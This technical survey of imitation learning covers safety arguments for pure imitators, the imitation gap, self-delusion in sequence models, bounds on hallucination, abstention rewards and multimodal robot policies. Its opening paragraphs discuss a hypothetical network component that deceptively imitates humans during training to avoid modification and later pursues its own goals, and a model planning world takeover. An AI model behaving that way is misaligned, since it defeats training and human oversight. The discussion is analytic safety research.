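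Another objection is that a goal-directed part of the network might deceptively imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then act on its own goals afterward. Cohen and Hutter answer that the network would still need another part to work out what a human would do. The deceptive part could only approve that answer, and a constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the deceptive part. They don't consider this argument conclusive because it depends on how the network is built.

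They answer two further objections by separating plans from their execution. A model that predicts a story about an AI taking over the world will write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know a plan that works. A model that simulates someone's planning produces the plan as part of a prediction, and nothing inside the model carries it out.

The argument covers systems that are trained only to predict what people do and that predict it well, including in situations where a mistake would be disastrous. A low average error doesn't guarantee good predictions in those situations. If an imitator takes an action in one episode out of a million that no demonstrator ever took, its forward KL rises by only 0.000001. Over 10,000 recordings, that changes the total log loss by 0.01, which is far too little to notice. But gaining control over humanity would presumably take a long series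 of competent steps, and a rare mistake is unlikely to start one.

Critics also point out that the data includes no recordings of what people do with sudden, unlimited power. The claim that few people in that position would accept extinction is plausible, but it comes from general knowledge of people, not from such recordings. We can also infer less from it about outcomes short of extinction, such as one group ruling everyone else.

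The argument assumes that the imitator can match people, so it doesn't apply to one that can't. Such an imitator may still be safe, as the robot with the blocks is, but that depends on which errors it makes. An imitator of a person aided by AI also needs a separate argument, because we can infer little about what the person and the AI might do together from what humans have never done.

Cohen and Hutter exclude reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners from their argument, because developers train these systems to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. They want regulators to restrict such systems. Most leading language models fall outside the argument for the same reason. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe these models as reinforcement learning agents that a KL penalty keeps close to a purely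 predictive model, and argue that the penalty may fail to constrain them. Christiano's remedy for the blocks, training the robot to maximize a score, would also turn a pure imitator into the kind of system that Cohen and Hutter want restricted.

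## What happens when the demonstrator saw something the imitator cannot see?

The block-stacking robot could not match the person because its arm was too slow. An imitator with a perfect body and unlimited data can still fail to match its demonstrators if they acted on something it can't observe. Peng and colleagues' walking robot had this problem because it lacked its planner's map.

Suppose a traffic light is red 40 percent of the time, and drivers always stop at red and go on green. The imitator's camera doesn't show the light, and nothing else in the picture depends on its color. In the recordings, drivers therefore stop 40 percent of the time when the camera shows the same picture. An imitator that matches this frequency exactly stops at random at 40 percent of crossings, regardless of the light's color.

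| Share of all crossings | Red light | Green light |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers stop | 40% | 0% |
| Drivers go | 0% | 60% |
| Imitator stops | 16% | 24% |
| Imitator goes | 24% | 36% |

The imitator runs a red light at 24 percent of crossings and stops at a green light at another 24 percent, though no driver does either. The drivers stopped because of the light, but the imitator cannot see it, so their stops look random in its data.

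More recordings would only confirm that drivers stop 40 percent of the time. Always taking the most common action doesn't help either, because the imitator would then run every red light. A person who couldn't see the light would probably treat the intersection as if it had a stop sign. If the penalty is 100 for running a red light and 1 for an unnecessary stop, always stopping gives an average penalty of 0.6 per crossing, while matching the drivers' frequencies gives 24.24. As with slow stacking, no demonstrator showed the best available behavior.

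### The best match is an average over what is hidden

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the demonstrator's policy and the best imitation of it the imitation gap. Let $o$ be what the imitator observes and $h$ what only the demonstrator knows. Cloning minimizes the average log loss, and since the imitator's policy can't depend on $h$, we can sum over $h$ first:

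$$-\sum_h P(h\mid o)\sum_a \pi_E(a\mid o,h)\ln\pi(a\mid o)=-\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid o)\ln\pi(a\mid o),$$

$$\text{where}\quad\bar\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_h P(h\mid o)\,\pi_E(a\mid o,h).$$

The right side is smallest when $\pi=\bar\pi$, so the best match is the demonstrator's policy averaged over the hidden information, provided the imitator can represent that average. At the intersection, the remaining forward KL is 0.67, which equals the entropy of the imitator's random stopping. The formula also applies to the two guards, where the hidden information is the guard's name.

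Averaging the demonstrator's actions can be much worse than what the imitator could do with its own information. Weihs and colleagues describe a corridor with a goal at one end. Suppose the imitator starts ten steps from each end and sees only one step ahead, while the demonstrator knows which end has the goal. If training covers every position and history equally, the imitator learns to step left or right at random until it sees an end, and it needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal. Walking toward one end and turning back if the goal isn't there takes 19 steps on average, and the demonstrator needs 10.

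Imitation is sometimes possible even when the demonstrator saw something the imitator cannot. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for working out when proper imitation is possible and which policy achieves it. Its example of hidden information is car horns, which are missing from purely visual recordings.

### The poisoned doors

Weihs and colleagues built a task in which an imitator does badly because it cannot see what the demonstrator sees. An agent chooses one of four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a ten-digit code, which never changes. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and their order changes every time. The demonstrator knows the order and always takes the door that gives 2. The imitator learns to pick one of those three doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3, although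 entering the code would earn 1 every time.

Learning from reward alone fails for a different reason. Each digit has three possible values, so the agent would have to find the one correct code out of 59,049 by chance.

Their remedy, ADVISOR, uses imitation where the demonstrator is predictable and reward elsewhere. It trains a second policy purely to imitate, using only what the imitator can observe. The distance $d$ between the demonstrator's choice and this second policy then sets the weight of imitation in each state:

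$$\text{loss}=w\cdot\text{imitation loss}+(1-w)\cdot\text{reward loss},\qquad w=e^{-\alpha d}.$$

When the agent chooses a door, the second policy gives each of the three doors a probability of 1/3, so with KL divergence as the distance, $d=\ln3$. If $\alpha=4$, the weight of imitation is 1/81. The digits of the code are always the same, so when the agent enters them, $d$ approaches 0 and the weight approaches 1. The agent can learn from reward which door to choose and from the demonstrator how to open it.

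In another task, the agent had to cross a field of lava in the dark. It could turn on the light, but the demonstrator, who knew the map, never did. The scores below are averages for the best of ten randomly chosen training settings.

| Training | Poisoned doors | Dark lava field |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation alone | −0.59 | 0 |
| Imitation and reward, in sequence or in a fixed mix | −0.17 | 0 |
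| Methods based on recorded demonstrations | −0.09 | 0 |
| ADVISOR and its variants | 1 | 0.80 |

Weihs and colleagues designed these tasks to expose the gap, so the size of the advantage isn't typical. In simulated homes, an agent steering toward given coordinates succeeded 88 percent of the time with ADVISOR, compared with 79 percent with reward alone and 77 percent with imitation alone. When the agent had to search for an object, it succeeded 30 percent of the time with ADVISOR, slightly less than the 32 percent with reward alone, and only 14 percent with imitation alone. A demonstrator that takes the shortest path to the object never shows how to search. ADVISOR also requires a reward, which imitation learning usually lacks.

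### Why a wrong guess grows firmer

Giving the imitator a memory can introduce another error. In the recordings, a demonstrator's past actions reveal what the demonstrator knew. For example, a driver who is already braking has probably seen a red light. But once the imitator is driving, the past actions are its own, and it chose them without seeing the light, so they aren't evidence that the light is red.

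*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting mistake a self-delusion. Its simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. An imitator trained on recordings of the demonstrator picks a box at random, then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, because the demonstrator always found it in the recordings.

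Their longer example shows how such a belief can survive contrary evidence. There are five slot machines. The best pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The demonstrator knows which is best and plays it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. Let $\theta$ be the best machine, $a$ the machine just played and $o$ the result. An imitator that treats its own play as if it were the demonstrator's updates its beliefs by

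$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

Suppose the imitator plays machine 3, which is not the best, and wins nothing. A loss is only a third as likely if machine 3 is the best as if another machine is. But the demonstrator would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. Together, these two factors make the imitator's odds that machine 3 is the best twice what they were before it played and lost.

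The correction is to treat the imitator's own action as an intervention, meaning an action set from outside, which carries no information about what would normally have caused it. The middle factor drops out:

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Belief that it is the best, own plays as evidence | Belief that it is the best, own plays as interventions |
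|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 3% |
| 3 | 67% | 1% |

Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the imitator treated its own plays as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, playing that machine in 19 rounds in one of them. When it treated its plays as interventions, it came to favor the best machine in all three. The corrected imitator uses a method known as Thompson sampling: it draws a guess about the best machine from its current beliefs, plays as the demonstrator would if that guess were right, and learns only from the result.

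An imitator is sometimes right to learn from its own actions. If the guards' imitator remembers that it first turned left, it keeps to the left loop, because that turn marks the patrol as the left-hand guard's. If it treated the turn as an intervention, it would go back to tossing a new coin at every pass. Unlike opening a box, which has no effect on where the prize was, the imitator's first turn can determine which plan it follows. Ortega and colleagues therefore stress that the correction requires knowing what causes what.

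They also apply the argument to language models, whose own earlier words become part of the text they continue. In an imagined dialogue, a fast-food ordering system keeps announcing cheeseburgers after the customer corrects the order to tacos. The difference between the two updates is small when the rest of the text supplies the missing information, such as the menu.

Training can build in the correction if a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact can correct the imitator's own actions, as in DAgger. Recordings alone are not enough in general, because once the imitator departs from a recording, the rest of it no longer shows what would have happened. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

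### When the imitator can find out

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) identify when an imitator can catch up with the demonstrator during an episode. The hidden information must stay the same throughout the episode, the imitator's observations must eventually reveal it, and early mistakes must be recoverable. Under these conditions, an imitator that remembers the episode and was trained by acting in the environment can match the demonstrator's average reward in the long run.

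The guarantee for cloning from recordings is much weaker than the one for methods that train by interaction, such as GAIL and DAgger. With interactive methods, the long-run gap in average reward between imitator and demonstrator depends only on the errors that remain late in the episode. The bound for cloning adds up all the errors from the start, and in some tasks the gap is that large even though the errors shrink to zero.

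One experiment tested this with five slot machines and noisy feedback on whether each choice was right. Interactive training matched the demonstrator after 2,000 steps wherever the feedback carried any information. Cloning worked in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, the cloned imitator could repeat its first choice indefinitely, and it was right one time in five.

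In the previous example, a loss strengthens a wrong guess whenever the demonstrator's preference for the best machine is a stronger signal than the feedback. A demonstrator who is right 60 percent of the time picks the best machine six times as often as each of the others, so feedback must be right more than six times in seven, or 86 percent of the time, to correct the guess. A better demonstrator makes the error harder to correct. If the demonstrator is right 90 percent of the time, feedback must be right more than 97 percent of the time.

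Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated running. The demonstrator knew the target speed. In one setup, the imitator was told only whether it was running too fast or too slow, and in another, it was told the target after 200 steps. Giving the imitator access to the last five steps made cloning worse but didn't cause a sharp decline with DAgger.

The traffic light example doesn't meet these conditions, because the light's color changes from one crossing to the next and a car can't recover from a collision. A car could still infer the light's color by stopping and watching the cross traffic, but the drivers never demonstrated that. Some imitators instead ask for help when unsure, an approach that comes up again with KL penalties.

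### Why a calibrated language model invents facts

Someone who writes down a friend's birthday usually knows it. A language model that never saw the date can still learn that such sentences contain an exact date. Without the writer's knowledge, all 365 dates are about equally likely, so the model writes one of them and is almost certainly wrong. Picking a date at random best matches how such sentences end, even though no writer would do it. These plausible falsehoods are usually called hallucinations.

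Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on how often this happens. They call a model calibrated if its probabilities are right on average: among statements that it produces with a given probability, the average probability in real text is the same. Their bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{rate of invention}\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

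Here $n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by $n$. The term $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true to false statements of the relevant kind.

We can estimate how much is missing from the training data by counting the facts that appear only once. If the training documents are in random order, the fact in the last one is new exactly when it appears in no other document, so the chance that it is new equals the share of documents whose fact appears only once. The chance that the next document after training contains a new fact is almost the same. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

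Kalai and Vempala use the example of posts about who ate what, where and when. If half the posts in a sample of a million report a lunch mentioned nowhere else, about half of future posts will also report new lunches, so a calibrated model must give about half its probability to lunches it hasn't seen. It can't distinguish the real ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous. If false statements outnumber true ones by a million to one, then with 99 percent confidence, at least 49 percent of a perfectly calibrated model's posts will be false.

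A model could avoid this by only repeating lunches from its training data. But pretraining minimizes the forward KL, which is infinite for a model that rules out real lunches it hasn't seen.

The bound rests on assumptions that partly favor the model: every training document is true, contains at most one fact, and is an independent sample. The most important assumption is that the facts are arbitrary, so that after training every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Arithmetic doesn't fit this assumption, because a model can learn its rules. References to published papers count as arbitrary, but few appear only once in the training data, so the bound gives little reason to expect a model to invent them. Kalai and Vempala suspect that invented references have other causes, such as limited model capacity.

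In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the bound to models that answer prompts and may reply "I don't know". If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a model fresh from pretraining to be wrong on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. Their exact bound subtracts some error terms, so with 100 million training examples it guarantees an error rate of at least about 18 percent for a calibrated model. They also explain that pretraining leads to calibration because, if a model gave the wrong total probability to the statements it favors, rescaling that total would lower the training loss.

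### Objections and tests

Some systems can avoid invention despite the bound. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" invents nothing, though it isn't calibrated. But giving up calibration is not enough. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove under similar assumptions that if a model still produces statements from outside its training data, some will, with high probability, be false. More training data alone doesn't remove the problem.

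Kalai and Vempala also state that their framework uses a limited notion of truth. A "fact" is whatever the source of the training data can contain, so a true sentence that the source would never contain counts as an invention. They add that real facts overlap and follow partial patterns, which could make the true minimum lower than their bound.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on how the share of facts seen once relates to the rate of inventions. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records and varied how often each record appeared. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, inventions rose from about 0 to 50 percent. The invention rate can stay below the share of facts seen once because miscalibration also rose. In further tests that included language models, repeating as little as 5 percent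 of the training examples cut inventions by up to 40 percent without loss of accuracy. Miao and Kearns caution against treating the bound as an equation, since the strength of each effect varied with the model and the data.

### Training models to abstain

People who don't know a birthday rarely write about it, so admissions of ignorance are much rarer in text than ignorance is among people. A model therefore needs training besides imitation to learn to abstain, and the usual rewards don't provide it. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 90 percent sure, and subtracting 9 points for a mistake. An answer with probability $p$ of being right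 then scores $p-9(1-p)$ on average, which beats the 0 for abstaining only when $p$ is above 0.9.

Announcing a penalty for mistakes may not be enough to make a model abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models of the time rarely abstained even when a mistake lost them 100 points, a rule under which answering improves the expected score only above 99 percent confidence. It therefore builds the penalty into training, with 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a chosen negative score for a mistake. *TruthRL* (2025) explains that with only two values, an invented answer and an abstention get the same score, so training favors neither.

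In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model trained with a reward that favored admitting uncertainty over a wrong answer came to abstain on 55 percent of the questions in PopQA, a factual test, and 27.5 percent of those in GPQA, a science test. A moderate KL penalty kept its accuracy at the level of the starting model.

But the reward for abstaining is hard to set. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the size of this reward determines how much accuracy a model loses in exchange for inventing fewer answers. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap", in which a fixed three-way reward pushes a model to abstain so early in training that it never explores the correct answers it could have given.

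## Do robot policies cloned from people average or waver between ways of doing a task?

Suppose two operators teach a robot arm to reach past a cup. One always goes around the left side and the other around the right. The camera shows the imitator everything that matters except which operator gave the demonstration. Many recent robot policies sample their actions instead of predicting a single one, and researchers have often credited their success to how they handle such disagreements. Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested that explanation, and their results at first seem to conflict.

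### What regression does with two right answers

A regression policy outputs one action for each observation, and training usually penalizes the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. As with the obstacle in the road, the mean of the recorded actions minimizes this penalty. If 60 percent of the recordings pass the cup on the left (−1) and 40 percent on the right (+1), the policy outputs −0.2 and hits the cup.

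Penalizing the absolute distance makes the median the best answer instead. With a 60–40 split the median is −1, so the policy goes left with the majority. With an even split, every answer from −1 to +1 has the same average penalty, so training doesn't push the policy away from the middle. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tried both penalties in *Much Ado About Noising*. The absolute penalty did better in five of six comparisons on two difficult manipulation tasks, but worse on three of the four task groups they reported from LIBERO, a benchmark with language instructions.

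This reasoning assumes that the conflicting actions follow the same observation, but real recordings rarely repeat an observation exactly. If the arm started slightly further left whenever the operator went left, a network can learn to switch sharply from one side to the other as the starting position changes. It then outputs one valid action for each starting position, even though the operators disagreed.

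### Policies that sample their actions

Several designs let a policy keep both ways of doing a task. The Behavior Transformer sorts actions into discrete classes, picks a class and refines the action with another network. Other policies add a latent code, a few extra numbers that specify which action to take when the observation allows several. Diffusion and flow-matching policies start from random noise and turn it into an action in small steps, so different noise can produce different actions.

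Flow matching has the simplest training objective of these. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a recorded observation $o$ and action $a$. Draw noise $z$ from a standard bell curve and a time $t$ between 0 and 1.
2. Mix the two into $I_t=ta+(1-t)z$, which is pure noise at $t=0$ and the recorded action at $t=1$.
3. Give the network $b$ the mixture, the time and the observation, and have it predict the direction from the noise to the action, $a-z$.
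4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error $\|b(I_t,t,o)-(a-z)\|^2$.

To act, the robot draws new noise and shifts it in small steps in the predicted direction. Pan and colleagues use nine steps.

The penalty is again a squared error, so the network again learns an average. But it averages only over the recorded actions that could have produced the mixture it receives. For an even split between −1 and +1, the best prediction at a mixture $x$ is

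$$b(x,t)=\frac{\hat a(x,t)-x}{1-t},\qquad \hat a(x,t)=\tanh\frac{tx}{(1-t)^2},$$

where $\hat a$ is the average recorded action given the mixture. At $x=0.25$, this average is 0 at the start, 0.11 at $t=1/4$, 0.46 at $t=1/2$ and 0.995 at $t=3/4$. An ideal sampler therefore heads for the middle at first and turns aside later. Positive noise ends up on the right and negative noise on the left. If the robot took the whole journey in one move, it would land on the mean, exactly like regression.

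Chi and colleagues' *Diffusion Policy* (2023) was an early and influential policy of this kind. Pan and colleagues recount that work from that year attributed the advantage of such policies to their ability to capture several modes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, credit the 2023 paper with demonstrating this ability over both short and long horizons. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Visuomotor Policies via Dynamics Alignment*, still introduce diffusion policies as models of multimodal action distributions, although they focus on predicting what an action will lead to.

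### The same networks with and without sampling

Pan and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had favored the sampling policies because those policies also used newer networks, so they trained the same networks by both sampling and regression. For the regression version, they replaced the noise and time inputs with zeros and trained the network to predict the action directly.

Their 28 benchmarks included single tasks and collections of tasks, with input from state measurements, camera images, 3D point clouds and language instructions. They used three network designs for most single tasks and fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model, for LIBERO. Flow policies beat regression by more than 5 percent on only a few tasks, mainly ones that require great precision.

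The table shows results, in percent, for four tasks with state measurements as input. In Push-T, the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. Kitchen requires four subtasks in any order, Transport requires sustained coordination, and Tool-Hang requires precise insertion.

| Task | Best network and checkpoint: flow / regression | Average over networks and late checkpoints: flow / regression |
|---|---|---|
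| Push-T | 98 / 95 | 93 / 87 |
| Kitchen | 100 / 98 | 96 / 90 |
| Transport | 88 / 68 | 69 / 50 |
| Tool-Hang | 86 / 68 | 66 / 46 |

Pan and colleagues base their claim of parity on the best network for each method. On average, flow still leads by about 6 points on Push-T and Kitchen, so regression seems to need a more careful choice of network and checkpoint. But the large gaps are on Transport and Tool-Hang, whereas researchers usually cite Push-T as an example of a task with several modes. Regression led on three of six tasks with 3D input, and flow led on two.

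### Looking for two modes inside the policy

In a more direct test, Pan and colleagues drew 64 actions from a trained flow policy for each observation and had the robot carry out their average instead of a single sampled action. With this averaging, a policy that goes left of the cup half the time and right half the time would hit it on every attempt.

| Task | One sampled action | Mean of 64 samples | Action from zero noise |
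|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The scores hardly change. Pan and colleagues also plotted samples at states where they expected a choice, such as the symmetry axis of the T-shaped block. They found one cluster in each case, and on Push-T every sampled path went to the same side.

These tests show that the trained policies rarely retain two distinct options, but they don't cover the operators' recordings. If the operators had split evenly between two ways of doing a task and the policy ended up using only one, it would pass the mean-action test as easily as a policy whose operators had all used the same way.

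Pan and colleagues next replaced the human demonstrators with a trained flow policy. They ran it from zero noise, so that it always acted the same way in the same situation, and kept its successful episodes as new training data. Flow policies trained on the original human recordings succeeded 78 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for regression. With the new data, flow succeeded 72 percent of the time and regression 64 percent. Flow therefore has some advantage even when the demonstrations contain no disagreement to capture. Pan and colleagues call the narrowing slight, but the gap fell from 20 points to 8. Some hidden variation in the human data could account for part of that drop, though the new recordings may also have been easier to imitate for other reasons.

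In a separate test on the Tool-Hang task, Pan and colleagues added delays to an artificial demonstrator, so that it sometimes moved and sometimes waited in similar states. The advantage of flow policies over regression policies did not grow.

Policies can also vary their behavior without sampling. Pan and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per method on Kitchen, and regression completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as flow did. A regression policy has no randomness of its own, so the variety must come from small differences between situations. This fits a network that switches sharply from one mode to another. Pan and colleagues also measured how strongly each policy's output responds to small changes in the situation, and regression was more sensitive than flow on Push-T, Kitchen and Tool-Hang.

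### A two-step policy without sampling

If capturing a distribution isn't what helps, something else about flow policies must be. Pan and colleagues looked for it by building a policy that shares some of flow's features but never samples. Its network $\pi$ answers twice, and training penalizes both answers:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\pi(o,0,0)-a\|^2+\|\pi(o,\,0.9a+0.1z,\,0.9)-a\|^2\big]$$

The network produces its first answer from the observation alone. For the second, it is given the recorded action with a little noise mixed in during training and learns to restore the original. When the robot acts, it has no recorded action, so it feeds 0.9 times its first answer back into the network and carries out the result.

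This minimal iterative policy roughly matched flow across the benchmarks. On Tool-Hang it succeeded 80 percent of the time. Removing either the noise or the correction step reduced this to 54 percent. With both steps but no penalty on the first answer, success was 42 percent. Pan and colleagues conclude that the gains come from correcting an answer in stages, provided that training supervises each stage and adds noise.

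If the cup demonstrations split evenly between left and right, the two-step policy's first answer is 0, and by symmetry the ideal correction leaves it there. If they split 60–40 in favor of left, the first answer is −0.2, so the network receives −0.18. That is much closer to the noisy left actions, around −0.9, than to the right ones, so the ideal correction is almost exactly −1 and the policy would go left every time. But inputs near −0.18 practically never occur in training, so a real network might do something else. The two-step policy's success is therefore strong evidence that a robot doesn't need the full distribution of actions, but weaker evidence that the recordings contain no choices, since the correction may settle some of them by majority.

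Pan and colleagues' own explanation is manifold adherence, their term for keeping actions close to combinations of what demonstrators did in neighboring states. Flow, regression and the two-step policy predicted held-out actions about equally well, but when they pushed the robot slightly off the recorded paths, flow and the two-step policy stayed closer to such combinations than regression did. This could matter most in precise tasks, where small errors in the wrong direction cause failure. They don't know why correction in stages has this effect.

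One of Pan and colleagues' illustrations also fits the older explanation, averaging. In Push-T, flow policies that take few steps produce paths that run into the block, and with more steps the paths go around its side. Pan and colleagues interpret this as better manifold adherence. But an ideal flow policy that takes a single step outputs the mean, so averaging left and right paths would also produce a path into the block.

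### Tasks where the choice is real

Datres and colleagues designed their synthetic navigation tasks to reveal averaging. The policy had to produce the whole path of 60 points from a single picture of the starting position, so small differences in later situations couldn't determine which route it chose. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | Valid routes | Regression | Flow | Diffusion |
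|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| Sequential | 4 | 0 | 91 | 89 |
| Corridor | 16 | 0 | 44 | 41 |
| Radial | 16 | 0 | 49 | 44 |

The sampling policies found at least 95 percent of the routes on every task, but over half of their paths on the two hardest tasks were invalid.

Datres and colleagues trace this to the smoothness of the sampler, which turns noise continuously into actions. If some noise leads left and other noise leads right, some of the noise in between must produce actions that are neither. Take a simple sampler that multiplies the noise by a slope and cuts off the result at −1 and +1, the two modes. With a slope of 1, 68 percent of samples land between the modes, compared with 8 percent for a slope of 10 and 0.8 percent for a slope of 100. A sampler must therefore change very abruptly to keep actions that belong to no mode rare.

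Their theorem limits how many modes can each receive a probability above $\tau$. If the modes lie at least $\Delta$ apart and the sampler's output never changes faster than $L$ times its noise, the number is at most

$$1+\frac{2\big(\sqrt{2\pi}\,|\Phi^{-1}(\tau)|+1\big)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\tau}\cdot\frac{L}{\Delta},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with probability $\tau$ below it. For $\tau=0.01$ this is about $1+545\,L/\Delta$, which allows 16 modes once $L/\Delta$ reaches 0.03. The trained flow policies had ratios between 1.7 and 18, so this limit alone doesn't explain their failures.

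The trade-off between abruptness and invalid actions fits the measurements better. On Circle and Sequential, the flow policy's ratios were 7.9 and 17.7, and almost none of the paths between two modes were invalid. On Corridor and Radial, the ratios were 1.7 and 2.6, and over half of such paths were invalid. This is only an association, because there were just four tasks and the number of routes also differed between them.

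### What a latent code has to carry

In a policy with a latent code, an encoder produces the code from the recorded action during training, and a decoder turns the code and the observation into an action. When the robot acts, no recorded action exists, so the policy draws the code from a distribution called the prior. Training penalizes codes that deviate from the prior, usually by their KL divergence from it times a weight $\beta$.

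Datres and colleagues use an identity that splits this divergence into the information the code carries about the action and the mismatch between the average code and the prior. The penalty therefore charges the policy for the very information it needs to tell left from right. With $K$ equally common modes and a probability $\rho$ of decoding the wrong one, the code must carry at least

$$\ln K-H_b(\rho)-\rho\ln(K-1),\qquad H_b(\rho)=-\rho\ln\rho-(1-\rho)\ln(1-\rho).$$

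For an error rate of 10 percent, this is 0.37 for two routes and 0.95 for four.

A policy can also ignore the code, which avoids the penalty but leaves a prediction error $C$. The best policy's total loss can't exceed $C$, so its code carries at most $C/\beta$. On Circle, $C$ is 0.459, which rules out the 10 percent target for any $\beta$ above 1.25. In practice, the policies failed at values of $\beta$ well below the limit. On Circle, success fell from 90 percent at $\beta=0.1$ to 17 percent at 0.31 and zero at 0.62. On Sequential, it was 94 percent at 0.01, 73 percent at 0.02 and zero at 0.04.

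ACT, an earlier robot policy with a latent code, has a default $\beta$ of 10. Datres and colleagues conclude that this probably produces policies with a single mode. With this $\beta$, on a task with the same $C$ as Circle, the code could carry at most 0.046 nats, far less than the 0.69 nats needed to identify one of two routes. The exact limit depends on the task and on how the loss is scaled.

Engineers can compare the codes with the prior as a group rather than one by one, which leaves room for a separate cluster of codes for each route. However, the prior may then produce codes that the decoder never learned to use. In one such policy, codes from the encoder gave valid paths 72 percent of the time, but codes from the prior did so only 57 percent of the time.

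### A surgical robot

Datres and colleagues also tested a physical robot on a model of the abdomen. The robot had to grasp a piece of bowel while avoiding a marked region that represented a tumor, and it could grasp safely on either side of that region. They recorded 45 demonstrations for each side and gave every policy 20 trials.

| Policy | Successes | Grasps of the forbidden region | Sides used |
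|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0 | 20 | neither |
| Flow | 19 | 1 | both, equally often |
| Latent code, KL penalty | 17 | 2 | both |
| Latent code, one group-level penalty (Sinkhorn) | 17 | 2 | one |
| Latent code, another group-level penalty (MMD) | 13 | 3 | both |

This is a clear case of the averaging failure, since the regression policy grasped the one place the operators had avoided. The difference between 0 and 17 successes in 20 trials is meaningful, though the difference between 17 and 19 is too small to mean much. The policy that used only one side did about as well as most of those that used both, so a robot has to choose a side to succeed at this task but doesn't have to learn to use both.

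### Balanced data, one-sided policies

Zhang and colleagues found that a diffusion policy can lose one of two ways of doing a task even when the training data is exactly balanced between them. They started the Push-T task with the block turned 180 degrees from its target, so pushing it clockwise or counterclockwise worked equally well. The recordings were split 43 to 57 between the two directions, but every training batch paired each recording with its mirror image.

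Ten policies, trained from different random starting points, each ran 50 times. On average, a policy took its preferred direction in 97.6 percent of its runs, and eight of the ten never took the other. The preferred direction differed from one policy to the next, so it was in effect chosen at random during training rather than in each run.

Diffusion doesn't have to produce this result. Zhang and colleagues also calculated the ideal noise-removing function directly from the recorded actions, and it produced both directions about equally often. From the same 256 draws of noise, it covered 174 different recorded actions, while the trained policies covered 2.6 on average.

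Zhang and colleagues blame standard diffusion training for pairing each recorded action with noise drawn independently of it. Robot actions have few dimensions and lie close together, so clockwise and counterclockwise actions look alike once noise is mixed in. The best squared-error prediction for such a mixture lies between them. An ideal policy separates the two as the noise decreases and turns away from the middle, as in the flow example. When they moved the trained network's input from one mode toward the other, its prediction changed only 5.6 percent as much as the ideal one. In their account, small accidents of training then tip nearly all of the noise toward the same side.

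The repair changes only how actions are paired with noise. Within each batch, an algorithm chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance. Suppose a batch contains actions −1 and +1 and noise values 0.3 and −0.8. The algorithm pairs −1 with −0.8 and +1 with 0.3, for a total distance of 0.9 instead of 3.1. Over many batches, different regions of noise come to be paired with different modes, without any labels. The trained network's response rises to 45 percent of the ideal one.

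| Task | Most common mode, % of rollouts: standard / repaired | Task score, %: standard / repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97.6 / 65.0 | 95.2 / 95.4 |
| Stack Blocks | 96.7 / 80.0 | 96.7 / 96.7 |
| Place Bread | 95.6 / 66.7 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Humanoid, fruit to plate | 100 / 50 | 75 / 60 |
| Humanoid, can to bin | 100 / 50 | 100 / 90 |

The two humanoid results come from one training run each, with at most 20 rollouts per policy. The repair has to start at the right time. Using it from the beginning on Push-T lowered the score to 90.3 percent, and when it started late, 77 percent of the rollouts still went in the most common direction.

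On two further tasks with four modes, the standard policy left one mode unused. With the repair, the policy used that mode in 16 percent of rollouts on the first task, but overall success fell from 100 to 93 percent. On the second task, it used the missing mode in 11 percent of rollouts, and overall success fell from 87 to 73 percent. Only 40 percent of the few attempts using the recovered mode on that task succeeded.

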